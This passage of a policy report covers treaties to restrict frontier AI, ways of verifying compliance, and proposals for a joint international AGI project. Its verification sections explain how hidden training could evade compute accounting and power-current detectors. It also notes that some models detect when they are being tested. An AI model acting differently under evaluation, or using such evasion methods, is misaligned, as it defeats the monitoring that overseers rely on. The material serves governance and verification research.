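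Finke recommends restricting AI for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments had not agreed on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

#### Leaving early

Under Finke's proposal, a country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a state outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and respond.

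The Scher draft makes leaving much harder. A country must give a year's notice and, before it leaves, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it then tries to build superintelligence, it can still face sabotage or attack. These terms prevent a country from building up its industry under the agreement and then leaving to race. They could also discourage governments from joining, and a nuclear power might refuse to give up its chips.

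The proposals also differ in what happens if governments cannot agree. Under Finke's proposal, the limits would expire unless governments agreed to extend them, so a country that wanted to resume development could end them by refusing. The Scher draft has no end date, and relaxing its limits requires the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the limits in place after the danger had passed, just to hold back its rival.

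## Checking that other governments comply

Governments are reluctant to accept a limit if they cannot check that their rivals are keeping it. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), they disagreed over how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets offered three. That summer they banned tests everywhere except underground, where they could not check compliance without inspectors.

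A secret training run is much harder to notice from abroad than a nuclear explosion. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that to check compliance with an agreement limiting AI, governments need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the models trained on them can do. If the agreement also restricts research, they need to know what researchers are working on.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what a country declares from looking for what it has left out. Declarations are easier to check because they give inspectors a specific claim to test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a country can demonstrate a capability it has, but cannot easily prove that it has no secret laboratory. The limited supply of chips makes this problem more manageable,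 because a chip that inspectors can see doing permitted work is not being used in a secret project.

### Finding the chips

An international register would list every advanced chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors would compile it from the sales records already kept by the few companies that make such chips, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC, and follow each chip through its later sales. The register would reveal commercial information about customers but nothing about their models. No such register exists, and one started today would have gaps where owners had resold or smuggled older chips.

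A chip could also help confirm its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examines location checks as a way to enforce American export controls, which large-scale smuggling has undermined. Armed forces would object to such checks, because an enemy could use the locations of their chips to plan an attack.

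Checking by satellite and power records requires less cooperation. Satellites can photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and intelligence agencies can estimate how much electricity a site uses. Governments already do this, and nuclear treaties from the 1970s onwards forbade the parties to interfere with each other's satellites. These methods show the rough size of a data centre, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. They also miss small sites. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, but a site with 16 of these chips draws about as much as ten electric heaters.

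Inspectors on the site can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and see how cables connect them. This is more intrusive, because they may notice things that have nothing to do with the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a strong precedent, since it lets inspectors visit any facility in a member state at short notice. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever requested such a visit. Inspectors could visit declared data centres today if governments let them in.

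### Checking what the chips are doing

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it and can produce a signed statement of which program ran. In theory, inspectors could use this to check whether the program was permitted without learning anything else. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this good enough for ordinary commercial models, but warns that it was not designed to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. It is also impossible to check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust what an American chip reported. Better features would take years to design and bring into wide use.

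Governments could instead attach separate devices to existing chips. One such device, a network tap, records the data that chips exchange, which differs between training and other work. That data can include the model itself, so the tap would keep only a short fingerprint of the data. Such devices can use older and simpler chips, which both countries could inspect or make together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and install some external devices after only several months of concentrated work, though they say the cost and difficulty of using network taps on a large scale remain unclear.

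A sensor on the power cable reveals less. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a loop of wire around an AI chip's supply cable and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, meaning idle time and the running of existing models. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip switched between permitted work and hidden training, the detector caught all 188 episodes, usually within about three seconds.

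The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The operator could cause a worse problem by secretly training a model while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like. The detector can then classify training as normal and miss it later without giving any sign of failure, so inspectors would need to supervise the first recording closely.

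#### Repeating part of the work

If an agreement allows some training, inspectors can rerun samples of it to check that a developer described it truthfully. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments. After each one, it gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, which is a short string computed from the code, data and model weights. The string does not reveal any of these, but it lets inspectors detect whether the developer later substitutes different ones.

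The inspectors then choose 60 segments at random, repeat them in a secure facility and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 50 of the 1,000 segments, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or just over 95%. The check would use 6% of the compute of the original run. The developer would also have to bring its code, data and weights into the facility, so this is one of the most intrusive methods unless the facility can keep that material secret.

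This method is still experimental. Chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a computation, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. Inspectors also need a way to detect code and data designed to pass a partial check, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

For models that are already running, mathematical proofs may replace some of the repetition. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Such a proof could show that a data centre used a permitted model for its declared work, but not what else the data centre did.

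The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends starting with a rule that chips may only run permitted models, and checking training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most effort into that approach, because checking training, though harder, would let some training continue. A country might not sign an agreement if it expected its laboratories to stay closed until somebody invented the tools for checking training.

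Governments could check a complete shutdown without tools that verify what a data centre is computing, because a data centre that is switched off uses hardly any electricity. David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after a few years of serious work. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armed forces would be unlikely to let a rival examine them.

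### Accounting for a data centre's compute

Even if inspectors confirm all the work a data centre declares, the centre may also have done undeclared work. Compute accounting tests for this by comparing the declared work with the most the chips could have done.

Take a data centre with 1,000 H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so its capacity for the month is

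1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million = 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The operator declares how it used the month, and inspectors check each entry:

| Use of the chips | Operations | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Repeat a sample of the answers |
| Approved training | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | Repeat a sample of the segments |
| Idle time (unused capacity) | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | Read the power meters |
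| Unexplained | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | |

The unexplained 10²³ operations could be a secret training run or a measurement error. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval for training above 10²² operations, a tenth of that amount. If inspectors can account for the chips' work only to within 5% of capacity, the error could be as large as 1.3 × 10²³ operations a month. Over eight months, that would be enough to hide a run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the draft bans training. To rule out an unapproved run of 10²² operations in a single month, inspectors would need to account for the chips' work to within 0.4% of capacity.

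Hidden training runs are harder to detect in large data centres. With 100,000 chips, a 5% error is 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations a month, enough to hide a run of 10²⁴. The operator might also exaggerate how much computing its declared work required. Baker and colleagues therefore want better ways to calculate how efficiently a job could have run. Inspectors could use electrical-current sensors to see whether the unexplained work looked like training.

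### What people can reveal

A secret project needs people to build and run it, and any of them might report it. Scher suggests anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who expose financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical plants. They would compare the answers with each other and with the project's records. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, though this would make it harder for the researcher to accuse that government of cheating. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

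Whistleblower schemes and interviews require no new technology, so governments could start them quickly. They intrude more on people than on machines, and a repressive government could use the same powers to find and punish its critics. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on these methods alone, because a government can choose loyal staff, tell each of them very little, and threaten anyone who talks.

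Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent methods: security features in chips, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they were fully independent, together they would have an 88% chance. In Gan's model, described earlier, deterring cheating required about a 32% chance of exposure. But the methods could fail together, because a government that builds a secret site with unregistered chips and trusted staff avoids most of them at once.

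### When the forbidden thing is an idea

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support restrictions on research, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects. Such restrictions are hard to check mainly because early experiments can be very small. A better training method may begin as a few lines of code. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, who found that developers had made about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

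Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers need more chips to learn which are useful. They also need large data centres to train a powerful model using the ideas that work. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of every large training run for undeclared methods. A secret group might still invent a new method, but it would risk discovery if it used that method in a monitored data centre.

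Inspectors could require researchers in laboratories that have declared their work to register experiments in advance. Inspectors could also station auditors in these laboratories permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Permanent auditors would see much that a company wants to keep secret. An AI system could instead review the code and report only possible violations to inspectors. It would need to be good at the task and resistant to manipulation, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had seen all the code.

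Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted compute and methods do not explain. An unexpected jump would justify an investigation but would not prove cheating, because researchers cannot predict a model's abilities precisely. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

AI systems that can do research themselves weaken several of these checks. A secret project needs fewer people who could report it, and anyone with the model weights and enough chips can run many copies. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can read an AI's work only on chips they know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

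### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A fixed limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that many had used far less. Outsiders had generally assumed they used more.

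backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. Plan A, for example, would make research public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every data centre large enough to use it. If frontier models need fewer chips than expected, a hidden data centre could become dangerous sooner. A reply by Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish had spoken of most models, so the strongest ones may have needed more. Even so, a limit of 10²⁶ would not have stopped most of that year's Claude models.

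The speed of the erosion depends on how fast algorithms improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the gain at about threefold a year, while Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold. Somebody with 1,000 hidden H100s would need about three years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. After two years of threefold gains, they could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about four months, and after two years of sixfold gains, in about one month.

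Under the Scher draft, nobody would have to declare a group of 16 H100s. These chips would need almost 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but if training methods became six times more efficient each year, after four years the same chips could match the result in about eight weeks. The actual speedup may be smaller, because a method that saves compute in a huge data centre may save much less on 16 chips. The draft restricts research as well as chips because such gains are possible.

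Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. At the sixfold annual rate, a hundredfold reduction in compute takes about two and a half years. If progress slowed in proportion to research, it would take at least 26. But progress might slow much less if AI systems did the remaining research.

Governments could also keep lowering the limit. To offset sixfold annual gains, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall below 10²¹ within four years. Eight H100s could perform 10²¹ operations in about a day and a half, so inspectors would have to police computing on a scale that Scher considers effectively undetectable.

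Another option is to limit what models can do rather than how much compute they use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan values loss as a research tool, but notes that it does not depend on the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make a model much more useful without changing its loss. Governments would also need to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of everyone's training data.

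### Showing compliance without showing secrets

To check a model's loss, abilities or training methods, inspectors need access to what governments and companies most want to hide. As algorithms improve, inspectors can learn less from counting chips and need this access more. Harack and colleagues compare the problem with Iraq under Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use the inspectors' findings to attack his regime.

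Inspections could also intensify a race by revealing who is ahead. In the 2013 race model, teams that knew each other's capabilities never faced a lower risk than teams that knew nothing. Suppose American inspectors confirm that a Chinese laboratory is within its limits, but also discover that it is two months behind rather than a year. The United States now has more reason to trust the agreement, but also to fear losing the race if the agreement collapses. A wide gap might instead reassure the leader and alarm the country behind.

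Governments can reduce this danger by agreeing that inspectors will report only whether a country has complied. This is easier with a rule about compute than with a rule about capability. If a model's algorithms remain secret, other governments learn little about how good it is from a report that its training run stayed below 10²⁴ operations, but they would learn much more from a report that a model passed or failed a test of its abilities, even without a score.

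Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build, guard and inspect. A developer would send it encrypted data, and the commitments made earlier would prove that the data was genuine. The data centre would run the inspectors' tests and release only the results, so both the developer's data and the test questions would stay secret.

Part of this already works on a small scale. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any organisation revealing its data to the others. But these organisations wanted the demonstration to succeed. A data centre that held American and Chinese state secrets would attract the best hackers of both countries, and in 2025 Harack and colleagues were still calling for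 a realistic plan to build one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust.

It is hard to release an inspection's conclusions without the evidence behind them, even when the inspector is friendly. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible explanations. A government that received only a yes or no from an inspection would have to trust that the inspectors had chosen the right one.

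Governments could also delay sharing sensitive records until they were out of date. That works well for slow activities, but a large data centre could far exceed the Scher draft's training limit in two weeks. A delay of several months would protect many secrets, but the other country would learn of a violation only after the model was finished.

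## An international project to build AGI

Governments need inspectors because their rivals' laboratories might be building something dangerous in secret. Alternatively, countries could replace those laboratories with one that they own and run together. If nobody else is allowed to build AGI, the project has no rivals and can stop for as long as its safety work requires.

A joint project would end a race only if every country capable of building AGI either joined or agreed not to build its own. Those countries would also have to ban frontier training outside the project, because otherwise the project would be one more competitor. The project would also have to protect its model weights and methods, since a thief could use them to start a rival project.

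### The plan to share atomic energy

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. Their report argued that inspections alone could not stop countries from making bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended.

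The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, but a country that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever its reason. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing the ones on its territory.

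The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific.

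That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, which proposes a modern equivalent, describes the plan as having nearly achieved its goals. The plan was further from success than the vote makes it look, because it was of little use without the Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb and tested it in August 1949.

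Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its work while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. If the agreement had then collapsed, the Soviet Union would have been further behind. The Soviet Union also expected America's allies to outvote it in the new authority. The United States wanted inspections to come first because it would have lost its leverage if it had disarmed before it could check for secret Soviet programmes. An AGI project led by the United States would face the same disagreements with China.

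### Four designs for a joint project

#### CERN for AI

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines none of them could easily afford alone. The scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, according to GCSP, a Geneva centre for security policy. People now use the name for very different institutions. CFG, a European think tank, wants one that would give Europe its own trustworthy AI and make its industry more competitive. That might benefit Europe, but it would add a competitor to the race.

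CERN publishes its results and has no monopoly; American physicists ran a rival accelerator for decades. A laboratory that closely copied CERN would therefore lack both the secrecy and the ban on rival projects that a joint AGI project needs. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, proposes adding an inspection agency and bringing frontier training into one facility. Under its plan, only countries that accepted checks on how they used their chips could import large numbers of them.

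In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a civilian project that companies and countries would join gradually. They would first make chips and data centres secure against the most capable states, then agree on a plan for safety, and only then pool their work on making AI more capable. If they pooled that work first, someone could steal the results before anyone knew how to use them safely. Brundage says the idea still lacks a detailed plan that would suit the interests of companies and governments.

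Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He told an interviewer in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if all the other big companies agreed to one.

#### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, would do all the world's advanced AI research. Member states would make cloud companies block any other training run above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations.

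MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best of 2023, and look for designs that people could understand and reliably limit. They would build something more capable only after proving the existing system safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, which all members would share. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet for such designs, so a government that joined might be agreeing to an indefinite moratorium. They also leave aside whether governments would accept the plan.

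#### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom thinks countries could share AGI without founding a new organisation. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more private companies build AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government, probably the American one, regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and each foreign country's stake in a company might be capped at, say, 20%.

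Letting rivals buy shares in the leading company would be much quicker than a treaty because it relies on existing property law. It would also give them a reason not to sabotage the company. But Bostrom accepts that shares would not currently persuade a rival to abandon its own project. Investors would also have to believe that the United States would not interfere with the company just as it became the most powerful in the world. To make this more believable, Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving groups of foreign governments the means to shut down those in America.

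A person's influence would depend on wealth, which is very unequally distributed. Bostrom replies that a purely American government project would be even more unequal. On a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, he estimates the inequality of global share ownership at about 0.9. A project in which every American had an equal say and nobody else had one would score 0.96.

#### How they compare

The fourth design copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

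| | Who builds AGI | Who is in charge | What happens to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (Brundage's version) | One civilian project, possibly at several sites | Companies and countries, under rules still to be agreed | They join, or fall far behind |
| MAGIC | One secure facility | Member states | Governments ban them |
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies under contract | Governments, with votes based on investment | Members ban them, and other countries that allow them lose AI trade |
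| Open global investment | One or more private companies | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | They may continue unless governments add a ban |

MAGIC would do the most to end a race, but governments would have to give up the most to create it. Open global investment would require the least from them but would leave most of the competition in place. The Intelsat model is an attempt at a compromise, and it has the advantage of a real precedent.

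### How Intelsat worked

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators it planned to build its own satellite network. The network would have needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served the busy routes between America and Europe. The American government wanted to reach developing countries too, partly to win them over from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union put the first person in space in April 1961, and the next month President John F. Kennedy announced plans for a global system. In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees among its fifteen directors, to build the system with other countries.

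American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote each. They negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia instead, and the group founded Intelsat in August 1964. Its members agreed on temporary rules and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and could reach every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

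Members paid for the satellites and received a share of the profits, as well as free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the equipment. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined.

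For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the European members could at first block a contract if they all opposed it. But after 60 days without agreement, the extra votes required for contracts, budgets and launches fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead with the support of the other three. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

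The permanent rules took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, ended COMSAT's control of management after a transition, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. American negotiators had expected this loss of influence and accepted it in return for control during the early years, when Intelsat was choosing what kind of satellites to use. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

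### What carries over to AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, argues that governments should consider Intelsat alongside the more familiar models of CERN and the Manhattan Project, but does not claim that Intelsat is clearly better. Like communications satellites, AGI will probably be mainly a commercial technology, but one with great strategic importance. Intelsat shows that the United States can lead such a project while its allies keep some power to block it, and that a small group can agree quickly if it leaves the hardest questions for later. Intelsat also chose a different kind of satellite from the one AT&T preferred, and Hadshar and MacAskill think a joint AGI project could similarly favour safer kinds of AI.

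They also discuss several differences. AGI matters more to armed forces, which makes governments less willing to share it. The United States also needs its allies more than it did in the 1960s, because it depends on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. That gives allies a better chance of getting good terms, but also a reason to hold out for them, which could slow negotiations.

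The comparison is weakest as a guide to ending a race. Intelsat's history is good evidence that allies can share an important technology, but not that rivals can. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's members could safely ignore Intersputnik, which remained small, because a Soviet satellite carrying telephone calls did not endanger anyone. Members of a joint AGI project could not safely ignore a small rival that might lose control of its system. The United States also created Intelsat partly to beat the Soviet Union in a contest for prestige.

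The promise to renegotiate might also be harder to keep. The United States gave up votes in 1973 partly because everyone had expected its technological lead to shrink. If AGI widened its lead, the United States would have less reason to give up power, as Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge. This is the same commitment problem that could lead a weaker country to attack before AGI arrives.

### MacAskill's proposal

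In January 2026, MacAskill turned the idea into a short draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He tentatively prefers such a project to an American government project, regulated private companies or a project under the United Nations, but expects many of the details to be wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which help make advanced chips. Other countries could join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise do. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project slow down at dangerous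 moments.

Members would ban training runs outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ operations, unless the project approved them and checked that the models could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change this threshold and would probably need to lower it immediately, since Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

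#### Votes and safeguards

Countries and companies would own the project in these proportions:

- **The United States** would have 52%.
- **The other eight founders** would have 15% between them.
- **Countries in good standing**, meaning those that did no unapproved frontier training and did not attack members, would share 10%.
- **Later members and private investors** could buy the remaining 23%.

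Votes would depend on ownership, but companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which company builds AGI, what values it has and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

With 52% of the votes, the United States would need almost all of its fellow founders, or votes from later members, to reach two-thirds. But this depends on whether the total includes shares that carry no votes. If it included only voting shares, and companies bought the whole 23% and the 10% reserve had no votes either, the United States would have 78% and could reach two-thirds alone. Only the rule about founders would then limit its power, and that rule appears in MacAskill's explanation but not in the draft treaty.

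MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project after it succeeds. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, and unlocking them would require the consent of two-thirds of those countries.

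#### Why the United States might agree

The United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and get first access to scarce chips. Allies could also pressure it by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill admits that such threats are unlikely in today's politics, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that superintelligence was close. The White House has rejected any "globalist scheme of control", which suggests that the United States would be hard to persuade even if it were offered a majority of the votes.

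### What the proposal offers China

China could not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse. Taiwan would not be one either, which might make it easier for China to join later. As a later member, China could buy shares, vote and purchase advanced chips. But even if it bought all 23%, the founders would still have 67% of the shares and could outvote it on every decision. It would also have no shut-off switch and no part of the encrypted weights.

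If China stayed outside the project but gave up frontier training, it would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get part of the 10% reserve. The project would divide half of the reserve equally among countries and the other half by population, so China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the whole project. If it kept training frontier models, members would cut it off from all AI-related trade.

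These are poor terms for a country whose laboratories are perhaps seven months behind America's. The promise about sovereignty would matter most to China, but the commitment problem would also make it hardest for China to believe. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to stop developing nuclear weapons while the United States kept its own, and China would have much the same reason to refuse.

#### Would an alliance without China end the race?

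In the 2013 race model, an alliance could help or do harm. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the laggard's enmity. Suppose the United States leads by 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.5, so American safety is 0.4. An alliance that doubled the lead to 0.4 would raise safety to 0.8. But if China saw the alliance as a bid to dominate it and its enmity rose to 1, safety would fall back to 0.4. If better terms instead reduced China's enmity to 0.4, safety would reach its maximum of 1.

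An alliance would therefore need to offer China much more than 0.9% to get it to stop racing. MacAskill recognises that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict, and includes benefits for outsiders partly to prevent this. Much larger training runs would undermine that aim, because Chinese officials could easily mistake them for an attempt to win the race as quickly as possible.

The treaty would still end the race at the frontier between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete more closely with one another than with any Chinese laboratory. The project could then use some of its lead over China for safety work. That decision would depend on the United States, which could set the pace of most work by simple majority.

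### A single point of failure

If one project builds the world's only AGI, a mistake by its leaders could affect everyone, and there would be fewer independent researchers to notice it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

However, extra laboratories are not a backup if any one of them can cause a catastrophe. Suppose five competing laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI. The chance that at least one does so is about 23%. A single project with a lower risk than that would be safer than the five together, even if it was much more careless than any one of them.

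*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests how to reduce that risk. The report is about an American government project, but an international one could use most of its ideas. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. The longer the pause, the more senior the people who would have to approve it. Before each new stage, such as using a model for the project's own research, the developers would have to convince a board of technical experts that it was safe. The board would need more than a simple majority to let them continue.

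One team would estimate the danger and another would manage it, so that the people who wanted to proceed would not be measuring the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends an emergency channel based on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Other staff would track rivals' progress, develop ways to verify international agreements, and set limits on how far AI could take over the project's research.

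These measures would work only if leaders were willing to act on the results. A single project would face no pressure from domestic competitors, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that it could still accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of foreign ones. An international board could be harder for one impatient president to overrule. But MacAskill worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic, which could make it incompetent as well as slow.

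### More members, more leaks

A project with more member countries gives spies more people and offices to target. If each of nine founders had an independent 5% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 37%. Dividing the encrypted weights among them would greatly reduce this risk, because a thief would need pieces from six founders instead of a copy from one. But a data centre has to decrypt the model to run it, so spies could still try to steal it there.

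Hausenloy and colleagues would disconnect MAGIC's systems from the internet and closely monitor its staff. As evidence that secrecy is possible, they point out that the American military hid the nature of the Manhattan Project while employing some 130,000 people. However, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the project with the British team, gave Soviet agents detailed information about the bomb. His case shows the danger of admitting allies, but a purely American project would not have been safe either, since the American physicist Theodore Hall also passed secrets to the Soviets.

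Brundage suggests dividing knowledge of algorithms among different groups, so that no single person could give away everything. This could conflict with the openness that a joint project needs, since members would have to trust work that their own experts could not see. He therefore proposes testing this division on a small scale first. He also warns against excessive secrecy about the project as a whole, because other countries might think its members were trying to race ahead.

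### A project that becomes a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a successful project could come to rule the world without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed. If an intelligence explosion followed, the AI might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Other governments would then have only as much power as the board allowed.

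A national project could gain the same power, and one government would then hold all of it. Forethought sees this as a reason to involve several democracies, which could resist if one of them became authoritarian. A private company is less likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first. But the government would then control a project it had seized in a hurry and without foreign partners. This is also a problem for open global investment.

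Forethought recommends fixed voting shares for each country, because if votes depended on population, a country could seize power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought also recommends making the rules temporary, since people may design a better system once they have AGI to advise them. MacAskill's draft would require new arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, though outsiders might be unable to enforce that deadline.

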